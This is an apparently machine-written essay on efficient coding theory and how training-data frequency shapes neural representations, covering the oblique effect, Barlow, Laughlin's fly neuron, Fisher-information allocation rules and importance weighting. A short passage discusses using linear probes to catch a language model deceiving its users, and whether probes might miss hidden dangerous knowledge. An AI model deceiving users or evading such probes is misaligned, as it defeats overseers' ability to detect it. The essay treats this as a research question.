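# Efficient coding and how training data frequency shapes what neural networks represent

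## What efficient coding means, in brains and in artificial networks

Efficient coding is a theory from neuroscience about how a nervous system with limited resources should represent what it senses. Its best-known prediction is that common inputs get more precise representations than rare ones. Artificial neural networks, including language models, show related patterns, but for different reasons. They learn common properties of the data earlier in training, represent many properties in a limited number of dimensions, and have limited capacity for storing facts.

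### The oblique effect

The standard example is how people see the tilt of a line. They easily notice when a picture hangs slightly crooked, but the same small rotation away from a 45-degree diagonal is much harder to see. Psychologists call this the oblique effect. *Do early neural correlates of visual consciousness show the oblique effect* lists cats, monkeys, pigeons, goldfish and octopuses among the animals that also show it on some task. The optics of the eye and the packing of its receptors contribute little. The effect probably arises later, in the visual cortex, where recordings from cats and monkeys have found fewer cells that respond best to diagonals.

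Edges in natural images are also mostly horizontal or vertical, according to *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, which adds that AI systems trained on naturalistic films show similar biases. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites work finding that horizontals and verticals already predominate in infants' own views at three weeks of age.

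Efficient coding would explain these facts, because it predicts that the visual system devotes more of its resources to the tilts it encounters most often. But a match between two patterns doesn't show that one causes the other. The most direct evidence on causation comes from experiments in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings with only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens later behaved as if blind to the missing orientation, and a disproportionate share of their orientation-selective cells responded to the one they had grown up with. These experiments show that inputs shape the code, but they are a weaker test of efficient coding than they seem, because never seeing a vertical line is very different from seeing diagonals somewhat less often than verticals.

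Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, studied people with ordinary visual experience. Ten people lay in an MRI scanner, saw a striped disc at some tilt, and after a short delay turned a line to match it, over 1,200 trials each. The researchers then estimated the precision of the code at each tilt twice, once from the answers and once from activity in the visual cortex. Both estimates peaked around horizontal and vertical and were lowest at the diagonals, which is roughly the shape of the orientation statistics in photographs. (The match is qualitative; the curves resemble each other without coinciding.)

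One detail here is easy to get wrong. The raw answers were actually *more* scattered near horizontal and vertical. But the answers also drifted away from those orientations: a grating slightly clockwise of vertical looked more clockwise than it was. This drift stretches the scale, so that two neighbouring tilts near vertical produce answers that lie further apart. The measure of precision that Zhang and colleagues used, Fisher information, takes both effects into account:

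$$J(\theta) = \frac{[1 + b'(\theta)]^2}{\sigma^2(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true tilt, $b'(\theta)$ is the rate at which the average error changes with tilt, and $\sigma(\theta)$ is the spread of the answers. (Strictly, the right-hand side is a lower bound on $J$. Treating it as an equality assumes that the steps after sensing add no noise that depends on the stimulus.) As a made-up example, suppose one degree of true tilt moves the average answer by two degrees, and the spread is 1.5 times as large as elsewhere. Neighbouring tilts are then still about a third easier to tell apart, since 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33. A code is precise in this sense if it separates nearby inputs well, even if the answers are biased and noisy.

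### Redundancy, from Attneave to Barlow

The theory grew out of information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The psychologist Attneave was the first to apply it to perception in this way. His 1954 paper, *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, used a picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk, drawn on a grid of 50 rows and 80 columns in which every cell was white, brown or black. A person who couldn't see the picture guessed the colour of each cell, row by row, moving to the next cell only after guessing correctly.

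Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six people who tried the task made between 13 and 26. They could predict most of the picture from the part they had already filled in. After a run of white cells the next one is usually white, and the right side of the bottle can be inferred from the left by symmetry. Errors came mainly at edges, especially at corners, where an edge changes direction. The grid could carry up to 6,340 bits of information. Attneave estimated that this picture carried between 34 and 156, which makes it 97.5 to 99.5 percent redundant. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message doesn't use, and Attneave proposed that a major function of perception is "to strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation."

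In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that each relay along a sensory pathway recodes its input to use as few impulses as possible on average while losing little information. A simple example is a relay with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. In any short interval, neither input fibre fires, only A fires, only B fires, or both fire. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average represents the most common of these inputs with no impulses and the rarest with an impulse in both output fibres.

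Suppose that out of 100 intervals, neither fibre fires in 80, both fire in 17, A fires alone in 2 and B fires alone in 1. Passing the input on unchanged takes 37 impulses (34 for the joint firings, plus 3 for the single ones). The economical code uses no impulses when neither fibre fires, one when both fire or A fires alone, and two when B fires alone, for a total of 21. The relay has to match its code to how often each input occurs, so the code becomes a crude record of the environment's statistics.

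The rare input now takes two impulses instead of one, but no information about it is lost, because Barlow deliberately left out noise. The claim that rare inputs get blurrier representations also requires a limit on how finely the code can distinguish inputs, which later versions of the theory add. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* lists the limits in its chapter *Principles of perceptual representation*: a neuron has a lowest and a highest firing rate, it can only send whole numbers of impulses, and random noise blurs what it sends. Reducing the noise or adding neurons takes energy.

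A neuron with ten distinguishable levels of firing conveys the most information when its inputs use all ten levels equally often. If half of all inputs fall within a narrow band, five levels should cover that band and the other five should cover everything outside it. Inputs within the band are then finely separated, while rare inputs are lumped together with their neighbours. Rarity therefore reduces precision when levels are scarce, but with enough levels, rare inputs could be finely separated too.

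Forty years after his first paper, Barlow argued in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that he and Attneave had put too much weight on compression. The two optic nerves together contain about 2 million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has something like a billion neurons, so the brain clearly isn't compressing its input into fewer and fewer cells. He still thought that the statistics of the input matter enormously, but had come to think that the best code depends on what the brain will use the information for. Any attempt to apply the theory to machines needs the same caution.

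### Activations, features and training

An artificial neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It takes numbers as input and passes them through a series of layers, which combine them with a large set of stored numbers called parameters. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A layer that computes 4,000 numbers produces a vector with 4,000 entries, or a point in a 4,000-dimensional space.

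A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as the text being in French. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space: make a passage French instead of English, and the point moves roughly the same way whatever the passage is about. (A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.)

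A language model learns by predicting text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The quantity that training reduces is an average over all $N$ tokens in the data:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

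Each term is the negative logarithm of a probability, which is also how information theory measures the information in a message. Because $L$ averages these terms, the benefit of learning a concept depends on how often the concept is relevant. If learning it improves the prediction of each relevant token by one bit, and one token in ten is relevant, $L$ falls by 0.1 bits. If only one token in a million is relevant, $L$ falls by a millionth of a bit, and training puts correspondingly little pressure on the parameters to represent the concept.

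Pretraining is the first, long round of training on general text. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding helpful answers. A concept can be rare in one phase and common in the other. Web pages seldom contain a polite refusal to explain how to build a bomb, but post-training data may contain many.

This procedure does not penalize the network for each impulse, as Barlow's hypothesis does for nerve fibres, and ordinary training does not explicitly penalize precision. But a network does have a finite number of parameters, finite dimensions in each layer, and a finite amount of training. Whether any of these runs short is an open question in each case, and saying that "the network has limited capacity" explains little without specifying what the capacity is for.

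### Presence, precision and detectability

Researchers often study what a network represents with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the network's activations to detect a concept in the input. The probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it works only if the concept shows up along some direction in activation space.

People often run together three different claims about a concept and a network. Take the concept of a speaker lying.

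- **Presence:** the network's activations carry some information about whether the speaker is lying.
- **Precision:** the activations separate similar cases well, such as a lie, an honest mistake and a statement that is true but misleading.
- **Detectability:** an outsider with a reasonable method and a reasonable number of examples can find the representation and read it.

A network could represent lying precisely but in a form that no linear probe can read, in which case the probe would fail because of its own limits. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example because the liars in its training examples use the word "honestly" more than other people do. And a rare concept may be harder to detect, however well the network represents it, because researchers may have few good examples on which to train the probe.

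Measurements of precision and detectability can come apart in brains too. In part of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues surrounded the striped disc with a ring of tilted stripes. This sharpened the brain's code for tilts close to that of the ring, and the gain appeared in the patch of visual cortex that handles the boundary between disc and ring. That patch was not necessarily where the researchers could read off the disc's tilt most accurately. (This is only suggestive, since they were comparing a *change* in precision near one tilt with decoding accuracy across all tilts.)

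### Frequency and importance

The basic form of efficient coding accounts for how often something occurs, but not for how much it matters. *Principles of perceptual representation* uses an example only to define its terms, but the example also illustrates this gap. An animal that meets a predator on one occasion in a thousand gets about 10 bits of information from the encounter, because it is so surprising. Averaged over all occasions, the presence or absence of predators provides only about 0.01 bits. A code that maximises average information therefore gains little by representing predators, even though they matter a great deal to the animal.

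Simple versions of efficient coding theory treat every bit as equally valuable. In *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007) thought such versions "must be wrong" about organisms, because some bits are worth more to an organism than others. Barlow had already proposed in 1961 that sensory relays detect "passwords" as well as reduce redundancy. Passwords are stimuli with a special significance for the animal, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap. Barlow expected them to be infrequent, and he didn't think this hypothesis excluded redundancy reduction.

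Likewise, the average loss that a language model minimises during pretraining does not weight tokens by importance. A token in a recipe counts as much as a token in a description of how to make a pathogen spread more easily. This raises the safety question of what happens to rare but important concepts if networks favour common inputs.

Whether a weak representation is a problem depends on the concept. Using a probe to catch a model deceiving its users requires the model to represent deception clearly enough for the probe to detect. In contrast, some developers remove documents about building weapons from the training data so that the model will represent that knowledge badly or not at all. If a probe then finds nothing, the model may lack the knowledge or may hold it in a form the probe missed, and mistaking the second case for the first could be dangerous.

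## How an optimal code divides its precision between common and rare inputs

### A neuron in the fly's eye

In the best-known early test of efficient coding, *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) studied one type of neuron, located one step behind the light receptors in the fly's compound eye. These neurons respond to contrast, which is how far the light departs from its average level, and their response rises smoothly from a minimum to a maximum. Laughlin compared this response curve with the contrasts in natural scenes and found that it roughly follows their cumulative distribution, so a contrast that exceeds 70 percent of those in the scenes produces about 70 percent of the full response.

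A curve of this shape uses every response level equally often. Let $F(s)$ be the fraction of contrasts below $s$, and let the response be $r = F(s)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The response is below 0.7 whenever the contrast is among the lowest 70 percent, which happens 70 percent of the time. The same holds for any other level $u$:

$$P(r \le u) = P(s \le F^{-1}(u)) = u$$

In an optimal code, each tenth of the response range covers a tenth of the inputs. With $M$ distinguishable levels and negligible noise, this gives the maximum of $\log_2 M$ bits per response.

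The slope of the cumulative curve at $s$ is the probability density $p(s)$, so the response changes fastest where contrasts are most common. If the noise has the same spread $\sigma$ at every level, then sensitivity is proportional to this density, with $\sqrt{J(s)} = p(s)/\sigma$, where $J$ is the Fisher information and $\sqrt{J(s)}$ measures sensitivity.

*Principles of perceptual representation* points out that the predicted curve has no free parameters. It comes entirely from measurements of scenes, so Laughlin couldn't have adjusted it to fit the neurons. This makes the match fairly impressive, though it concerns one early cell type and one simple property of the input. In 1997 van Hateren, who recorded from the same class of cells, noted that theoretical models still handled the large swings of light in outdoor scenes less well than real visual systems do.

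### Deriving the rule

The result for the fly is a special case of a more general rule. The smallest difference that a code can reliably detect is roughly $1/\sqrt{J(s)}$, so $\sqrt{J(s)}$ is the number of distinguishable steps per unit of $s$. Adding these up over the whole range gives the total number of steps, which we can treat as a fixed budget:

$$\int \sqrt{J(s)}\, ds = C$$

Capacity here therefore means precision. How the code should distribute its $C$ steps depends on what it is for.

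Suppose the aim is to maximise information. When noise is low, the information is approximately a constant plus $\int p(s) \log \sqrt{J(s)}\, ds$. The logarithm appears because halving the smallest detectable difference adds one bit, however large or small the difference was to begin with. A small number of extra steps at $s$ raises this integral in proportion to $p(s)/\sqrt{J(s)}$. At the optimum that ratio has to be the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a few steps from one value to another would increase the information. Therefore

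$$\sqrt{J(s)} \propto p(s)$$

Now suppose that the aim is to minimise the average squared error. The squared error at $s$ is about $1/J(s)$, so the code should minimise $\int p(s)/J(s)\, ds$. A small number of extra steps at $s$ now reduces the average error in proportion to $p(s)/J(s)^{3/2}$. Setting this equal everywhere gives

$$\sqrt{J(s)} \propto p(s)^{1/3}$$

If one value is 100 times rarer than another, a code that maximizes information makes the smallest detectable difference 100 times as large around the rare value as around the common one. A code that minimizes squared error makes it only about 4.6 times as large, since $100^{1/3} \approx 4.6$.

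The gap is this wide because squared error penalises large mistakes so heavily. Improving a typical error from 100 units to 50 adds one bit, and so does improving one from 1 unit to 0.5. But the first improvement reduces the squared error by 7,500 and the second by 0.75. A code that minimises squared error can't afford to neglect rare values nearly as much. (Neither aim takes into account how useful an input is, which would change the rule again.)

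Different aims can lead to the same exponent, so we cannot infer the aim from the exponent alone. *Principles of perceptual representation* describes a general solution by Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, in which the optimal $J$ is always some power of $p$. Their solution covers a task of telling two stimuli apart, with the same reward for every correct answer. The code that maximises the average reward in this task has $\sqrt{J} \propto p$, as does the code that maximises information.

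### What changes when neurons and impulses are limited

A brain's precision comes from neurons rather than a fixed number of steps. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, derived the optimal code for a population of $N$ neurons that together fire an average of $R$ impulses per second. Each neuron has a bell-shaped tuning curve, so it fires most at one preferred stimulus and less on either side. The code can vary the density of preferred stimuli and each neuron's peak firing rate, and the curves are narrower where the density is higher. Fisher information is then roughly proportional to the density squared times the peak rate.

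If the code maximises information, neuron density is proportional to $p(s)$ and all neurons have the same peak rate. Each neuron then covers an equal share of the probability, and the smallest detectable difference is proportional to $1/p(s)$, as before.

If the code minimises squared error, the density of neurons is proportional only to $\sqrt{p(s)}$, and neurons for rare stimuli have higher peak rates than those for common ones. The smallest detectable difference is proportional to $1/p(s)^{1/4}$, so it grows about 3.2-fold for a value 100 times rarer, instead of 4.6-fold. Rare stimuli do slightly better because the constraint is on average firing rate, and a high peak rate adds little to the average if the neuron seldom reaches it.

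For quantities such as loudness, many neurons fire more as the stimulus gets stronger, so a strong stimulus drives nearly the whole population and takes many spikes to encode. Ganguli and Simoncelli found that the smallest detectable difference in this case also depends on $1 - P(s)$, the probability of a stimulus stronger than $s$. When the code maximizes information, this threshold is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - P(s)}/p(s)$. If the stimuli follow an exponential distribution, $1 - P(s)$ is proportional to $p(s)$, and the threshold is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(s)}$. A value 100 times rarer then has a threshold only 10 times as large.

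| Aim | Limited resource | Smallest detectable difference | Growth for a value 100 times rarer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Distinguishable steps | $\propto p^{-1}$ | 100 |
| Squared error | Distinguishable steps | $\propto p^{-1/3}$ | 4.6 |
| Information | Neurons and impulses, bell-shaped curves | $\propto p^{-1}$ | 100 |
| Squared error | Neurons and impulses, bell-shaped curves | $\propto p^{-1/4}$ | 3.2 |
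| Information | Neurons and impulses, rising curves, exponential inputs | $\propto p^{-1/2}$ | 10 |
| Squared error | Neurons and impulses, rising curves, exponential inputs | $\propto p^{-1/6}$ | 2.2 |

In every row, rarer values get less precision, but the effect ranges from about a factor of 2 to a factor of 100. "Rare inputs get coarser codes" is therefore a weak prediction until someone specifies the aim and the resource.

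### Weber's law

According to Weber's law, the smallest noticeable change in a quantity is roughly a fixed fraction of that quantity. For example, if someone can barely tell 100 grams from 102, they should barely be able to tell 1,000 grams from 1,020.

Ganguli and Simoncelli show that this follows from the information rule if the frequency of a value falls off as $1/s$. Then $\sqrt{J(s)} \propto 1/s$, and the smallest detectable difference is proportional to $s$. Counting the distinguishable steps from some smallest value $s_0$ up to $s$ gives

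$$n(s) = \int_{s_0}^{s} \frac{k}{t}\, dt = k \ln\frac{s}{s_0}$$

which is a logarithmic code. If values range from 1 to 1,000, each factor of ten contains a third of the occurrences and gets a third of the steps, so the interval from 1 to 10 gets as many as the interval from 100 to 1,000. (The range does need limits, because a $1/s$ distribution over all positive numbers would have infinite total probability.)

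Weber's law on its own is not strong evidence that brains maximise information, because minimising squared error can also produce it. With a fixed number of steps and the same $1/s$ distribution, minimising squared error would make the smallest detectable difference grow only as $s^{1/3}$, or tenfold over a thousandfold range. But if values became rarer as $1/s^3$, the difference would grow in proportion to $s$, which is Weber's law. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring how often the values occur. Researchers have also found roughly logarithmic codes for numbers in language models, and the same caution applies there.

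### When the optimal code leaves something out

In all of the rules above, precision declines with rarity but never reaches zero. But the rules rest on an approximation that works best when noise is low. Ganguli and Simoncelli note that Fisher information can be a poor guide to the information conveyed when there are few neurons or few impulses. This is a problem for rare inputs, because an efficient code devotes few resources to them. If the rule predicts a smallest detectable difference wider than the whole range of the input, the code isn't really distinguishing anything there.

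Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how many bits a code needs to keep its average error, or distortion, below a given level. Bialek and colleagues use the example of a person pointing at a target, where more accurate pointing requires a command to the arm that contains more bits.

Suppose an input has several independent components, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the code should minimise their total squared error. If the code uses $b$ bits for a component with variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest error it can achieve on that component is $\sigma^2 2^{-2b}$, so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. A further fraction of a bit reduces the error more when the remaining error is larger, so the best strategy is to keep giving bits to whichever component has the most error left.

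When the budget runs out, every component that received any bits has the same remaining error, $D$. A component whose variance was below $D$ from the start never had the largest error, so it received nothing. The number of bits for component $i$ is

$$b_i = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{D}\right)$$

Engineers call this reverse water-filling, because one can picture $D$ as a water level and the code as representing only what rises above it.

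For example, let the variances be 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and let $D$ be 1. The components receive 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. The first bit given to the largest component reduces its error by 12, from 16 to 4, and the second reduces it by another 3. One bit given to the next component also reduces its error by 3. A bit would reduce the error by only 0.75 for the component with variance 1, and by less than 0.2 for the smallest. If more bits are available and the cutoff $D$ falls to 0.25, the components receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits.

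The code's output doesn't depend at all on components that get zero bits, so a reader can do no better than guess their average value. A coarsely coded component is still present but imprecise, and a better reading method or more examples may recover something useful from it. No method can recover an omitted component, because the output contains no information about it.

Reverse water-filling is about variance, but variance is closely related to frequency. A feature that has size $a$ in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and is otherwise absent, has variance $a^2 p(1-p)$. For a feature of size 1 that appears in half of all inputs, this is 0.25. If it appears in one input in 1,000, it is about 0.001. So other things being equal, rare features fall below the water level first. Other things often aren't equal, though: a feature that appears in one input in 1,000 with size 30 has a variance of about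 0.9, more than the common feature of size 1. (On-off features aren't Gaussian, so the exact bit counts don't carry over to them.)

### Is the theory too flexible?

According to Ganguli and Simoncelli, anyone who wants a precise prediction from efficient coding has to specify four things: which codes are possible, how much noise they add, how common the signals are, and what it costs to build and run the system. The theorist also has to choose an aim. With this much freedom, one could reasonably complain that almost any measured relation between frequency and precision is optimal for *something*. (In an artificial network, the developers choose the loss that training minimises, which removes part of the freedom. They don't choose which resource turns out to be scarce.)

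*Principles of perceptual representation* approximates the distribution of edge orientations in natural images with a curve in which horizontals and verticals are twice as common as diagonals. With a fixed number of steps, maximizing information would make the smallest detectable rotation twice as large at the diagonals as at horizontals and verticals, while minimizing squared error would make it about 1.26 times as large. Both aims predict an oblique effect, so telling them apart would require precise measurements of its size.

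Assumptions about noise matter just as much. Ferrari, Gardella and colleagues (2016), in *Closed-loop estimation of retinal network sensitivity reveals signature of efficient coding*, recorded from 60 output cells of a rat's retina while a white bar moved randomly across a dark background. They repeated one 0.9-second movement many times, along with slightly altered versions. During the experiment they adjusted the size of each alteration to find the size at which the altered movement could be told apart from the original 85 percent of the time from the cells' responses. The sensitivities they predicted from Fisher information, using a model of the responses, correlated well with the measured ones (0.82) but were always somewhat too high.

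They then calculated how sensitive the cells were to fast and slow back-and-forth movements. In the stimulus, fast movements were weaker than slow ones. Sensitivity peaked at about four cycles per second and fell for faster movements. This contradicts many classical versions of efficient coding, which predict that sensitivity is greatest where the signal is weakest, because boosting weak components evens out the output, much as Laughlin's curve evens out the use of response levels.

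Ferrari and colleagues reproduced this peak with a simple efficient coding model that included noise in the light receptors. Boosting a very weak signal also boosts the noise that arrives with it, so boosting stops being worthwhile when the signal is too weak.

I would call this a qualified success for efficient coding, because there is separate evidence about the noise. Photons arrive at random, and this randomness matters more in dim light, so an efficient code should average over a longer time there. *Principles of perceptual representation* cites an earlier experiment by van Hateren which found that responses to flashes do become slower and longer in dim surroundings. That makes the assumption about noise much less suspicious, because changing the noise had the predicted effect.

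### Barlow's objection and the reply

In 2001, Barlow revised the theory and questioned whether reducing redundancy is the right aim at all. He argued that an animal needs to estimate how often things happen, for instance to learn which events tend to precede food, and that a highly compressed code makes this difficult.

Ten on-off neurons can give about 1,000 situations a distinct pattern each, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. But each neuron is then active in many situations, so its activity doesn't accurately show how often any one of them occurs. In a simple model that Barlow developed with Gardner-Medwin, reliable counts required about as many neurons as situations, or roughly 1,000. A model with adjustable connections needed fewer, but still far more than 10.

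A code with roughly one neuron per situation would presumably give a rare situation about as many neurons as a common one, rather than dividing precision in proportion to frequency.

Ganguli and Simoncelli accept part of the objection. They argue that maximising information is a reasonable aim for the early stages of sensing, which serve many tasks, but think it unlikely to explain the specialised later stages that produce actions. They also show that their information-maximising code does encode how common stimuli are. Its neurons are most densely spaced where stimuli are most common, so a calculation that sums over neurons automatically gives common values more weight.

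In simulations, a fairly simple readout based on this fact came within 1 percent of the best possible squared error with as few as ten neurons, when they fired very little. When the ten neurons fired up to ten impulses each, its error was 25 percent larger than the best possible. These results answer Barlow for a single continuous quantity such as tilt, but not for counting separate events and their combinations, which was his main concern.

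The other reply is that efficient coding has made some specific predictions that proved accurate. Bialek and colleagues review years of recordings from H1, a neuron in the fly that responds to horizontal motion. H1 transmits at least half the information that its sequences of impulses could carry. When the range of speeds in the stimulus changes, its response curve stretches or shrinks to match, by an amount that maximises the information transmitted.

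### Working backwards from a code to its aim

Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, respond to the criticism that efficient coding is too flexible. They propose changing how often stimuli occur and inferring what the code optimizes from how it adapts, rather than assuming an objective and checking the fit.

Suppose a code has a fixed number of steps, and an experimenter makes one value ten times rarer relative to another. Once the code adapts, the smallest detectable difference around the first value should grow tenfold relative to that around the second if the code maximizes information, but only about 2.2-fold if it minimizes squared error.

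The full method also allows for the cost of neural activity, which the experimenter detects by presenting all stimuli equally often. If the adapted code is still more precise for some stimuli than for others, the cost of activity must be affecting it, whatever the aim. To test for the information aim, the experimenter calculates $p(s)/\sqrt{J(s)}$, which describes how often the code uses each part of its response range. Rast and Drugowitsch prove that only the information aim keeps this pattern the same however the distribution of stimuli changes, whether or not activity is costly. They also show how to measure the cost and the aim together, by using the measured pattern as the next distribution of stimuli and repeating this until the two match.

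They count H1 as evidence for the information aim because its pattern of use stays the same when the range of speeds changes. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiments they cite used Gaussian distributions that differed only in width. When $p(s)$ stretches, $p(s)^{1/3}$ stretches by the same factor, so a code that minimised squared error would also keep the same pattern of use. An experiment would have to change the shape of the distribution to distinguish the two aims.

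The finding that H1's rescaling maximises information is better evidence of what its code optimises. With Gaussian stimuli and a fixed number of steps, a code that minimised squared error would spread its sensitivity over a range about 1.7 times as wide as one that maximised information.

Rast and Drugowitsch demonstrated the fitting step of their method only on simulated responses. The method applies to one stimulus property at a time, and it assumes that the code adapts quickly while the noise in its responses stays the same.

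## Codes for inputs that are rare but important

The allocation rules so far penalize an error about a predator as much as an error of the same size about a tree. To account for importance, we can multiply the penalty for errors at each value $s$ by a weight $w(s)$.

### Adding a weight to the rule

With a fixed number of distinguishable steps, a code that minimises the weighted squared error has to minimise

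$$\int \frac{p(s)\,w(s)}{J(s)}\, ds$$

This is the same problem as before with $p(s)$ replaced by $p(s)w(s)$, so the solution becomes $\sqrt{J(s)} \propto [p(s)w(s)]^{1/3}$. If the code maximises weighted information instead, $\sqrt{J(s)} \propto p(s)w(s)$.

Suppose an animal meets a predator on 1 occasion in 10,000, and errors about the predator are 1,000 times as harmful as errors about anything else. Multiplying probability by relative harm gives 0.1 for the predator and 0.9999 for everything else combined. The predator's share of the total is about 1 in 11, so the code treats it as if it appeared that often. If all errors became 1,000 times as harmful, the code would stay the same, because only relative weights matter.

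How much precision the predator gains depends on the aim. Before normalisation, a weight of 1,000 makes the code 1,000 times as sensitive if it maximises weighted information, but only 10 times as sensitive if it minimises weighted squared error. (The animal's estimate of how often predators appear should stay at 1 in 10,000. Otherwise it would count their importance twice when deciding whether to flee.)

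Engineers use the same rule when they round a number $x$ to one of a few levels before feeding it into a calculation. In *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing* (2008), the weight is $\gamma^2(x)$, where $\gamma(x)$ is how steeply the result of the calculation changes with $x$. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally common and the calculation squares them, errors near 1 change the result most, and the best density of levels is proportional to $x^{2/3}$, which makes the levels four times as dense at 1 as at 1/8.

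That result assumes that every level takes the same number of bits to transmit. If common levels can have short messages and rare ones long messages, as in Barlow's relay, the best density is proportional to $\gamma(x)$ alone. Frequency then affects the length of the message but not its precision, so whether rare inputs are coded more coarsely depends on what kind of code the system can use.

### The sounds a locust's ear encodes best

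Most tests of efficient coding start from the stimuli in an animal's habitat and predict how its neurons encode them. In *Testing the Efficiency of Sensory Coding with Optimal Stimulus Ensembles*, Machens, Gollisch and colleagues (2005) instead searched for the sounds that a neuron encodes best, then compared them with the sounds in the animal's habitat.

Researchers recorded from single receptor cells in locust ears while playing snippets of a tone whose loudness fluctuated at random. The snippets differed in their average loudness and in the typical size of the fluctuations. After each batch, a computer estimated how much each snippet contributed to the information in the cell's response, then drew the next batch from values closer to those of the most informative snippets. In one typical run, the search settled after about 20 rounds.

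Which sounds were best depended on what the researchers treated as the response. When they counted only the number of impulses in 80 milliseconds, the best sounds conveyed about 48 bits per second, and the size of the fluctuations hardly mattered. When they also used the timing of each impulse, to within 2 milliseconds, the best sounds conveyed nearly 420 bits per second and had strong fluctuations, with a standard deviation of about 10 decibels or more.

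Most habitat sounds in the relevant pitch range, such as rustling grass, fluctuate much less than this over short times. With the timing code, they conveyed less information than any other natural sounds in the comparison. The songs of four grasshopper species came closer to the best artificial sounds but did not match them as a whole. Almost all the sounds that did match were short sections of song, usually the abrupt beginnings and ends of "syllables", which behavioural experiments had shown to be important to grasshoppers. These sections conveyed about as much information as the best artificial sounds. Machens and colleagues concluded that the receptors suit a collection of natural sounds weighted by behavioural relevance.

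This is good evidence that the code doesn't simply follow how common sounds are, provided that later neurons really use the timing of impulses. It is weaker evidence that importance shaped the code. The researchers picked out the matching sections by their resemblance to the best sounds, so the high information rate is unsurprising. Their method did not guarantee that those sections would be syllable edges. But simple model neurons also respond best to strong fluctuations, and Machens and colleagues think it likely that songs and ears evolved together, so the songs may partly have come to suit the ears.

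A neuron further along the hearing pathway illustrates this possibility. In one singing grasshopper species, it almost stops responding when a song contains gaps of 2.5 to 4 milliseconds, and females of that species reject such songs. According to *Neurophysiology goes wild*, the migratory locust probably has the same neuron. This suggests that the neuron evolved for some other purpose before these grasshoppers used it to judge songs, even though its response to gaps looks like an adaptation for choosing mates.

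### Changing the cost of errors in people

A cleaner test keeps the frequencies fixed and changes only the consequences of errors. In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) did this by asking 86 people which of two striped patches was closer to a diagonal. As in natural scenes, horizontals and verticals were the most common orientations, appearing about 3.4 times as often as exact diagonals.

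In the accuracy condition, every correct choice earned 15 Swiss francs. In the reward condition, the payoff rose steadily from 1 franc for choosing a horizontal or vertical patch to 46 for choosing an exactly diagonal one. The average payoff was nearly the same in both conditions.

The two conditions call for different codes. Suppose people err when both patches fall within the same distinguishable step, whose width around $s$ is $\delta(s) = 1/\sqrt{J(s)}$. The chance of this is proportional to $p(s)^2\delta(s)$. If all errors cost the same, the best code minimises $\int p(s)^2\delta(s)\,ds$, which gives $\sqrt{J(s)} \propto p(s)$. In the reward condition an error costs the difference between the two payoffs, which is roughly proportional to $\delta(s)$. The best code then minimises $\int p(s)^2\delta(s)^2\,ds$, and

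$$\sqrt{J(s)} \propto p(s)^{2/3}$$

Rare tilts have wide steps, so errors about them tend to lose more reward, and it helps to move some precision towards them. The smallest detectable rotation should be about 3.4 times as large at the diagonals as at horizontals and verticals in the accuracy condition, but only about 2.2 times in the reward condition.

As predicted, people improved more at diagonals during training in the reward condition than in the accuracy condition. Schaffner and colleagues summarised each code by the power $q$ in $J(s) \propto p(s)^q$, which should be 2 for accuracy and 4/3 for reward, a difference of 0.67. The fitted difference at the end of training was 0.38, a little over half the predicted value. Overall sensitivity in the reward condition did not change, so ordinary practice doesn't explain the result.

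The researchers also had people rotate a patch to match one they had just seen, before and after training. After reward training, their answers varied less at diagonal orientations and slightly more near horizontal and vertical ones. The second experiment trained people at only two of four places on the screen, and the change appeared only at those two. This suggests that the change happens at an early stage of vision, where cells still respond to particular parts of the visual field. The statistical support for the location-specific effect is moderate, with about a 4 percent posterior probability that it runs in the opposite direction.

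The experiment also has a confound, because diagonals were both the rarest tilts and the best paid. People might simply have attended more to whatever earned the most. Schaffner and colleagues' theory predicts that people should also become more sensitive to low-paying values if those were rare. Testing this prediction could separate the two explanations, but the researchers left it for future work.

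Strictly speaking, the experiment did not vary $w(s)$ either. It changed how the penalty grew with the size of the error. The payoff rose by the same amount per degree everywhere, so confusing two tilts one degree apart lowered the payoff equally at every tilt.

Another of their simulations illustrates this distinction with an animal for which food with a medium amount of salt is best, and either too little or too much is bad. The optimal code is *less* precise around the best amount than on either side of it. Amounts close to the best are about equally good, so confusing them does almost no harm. The weight should therefore reflect how much harm it does to confuse an input with its neighbours, which can be small even for the most valuable input.

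Schaffner and colleagues also found that a response curve derived from $p(s)^{2/3}$ fits Laughlin's recordings from fly neurons better than his cumulative curve does, though neither curve has free parameters. But they call this evidence anecdotal, since nobody knows how contrast relates to a fly's rewards.

### Varying capacity, frequency and task separately

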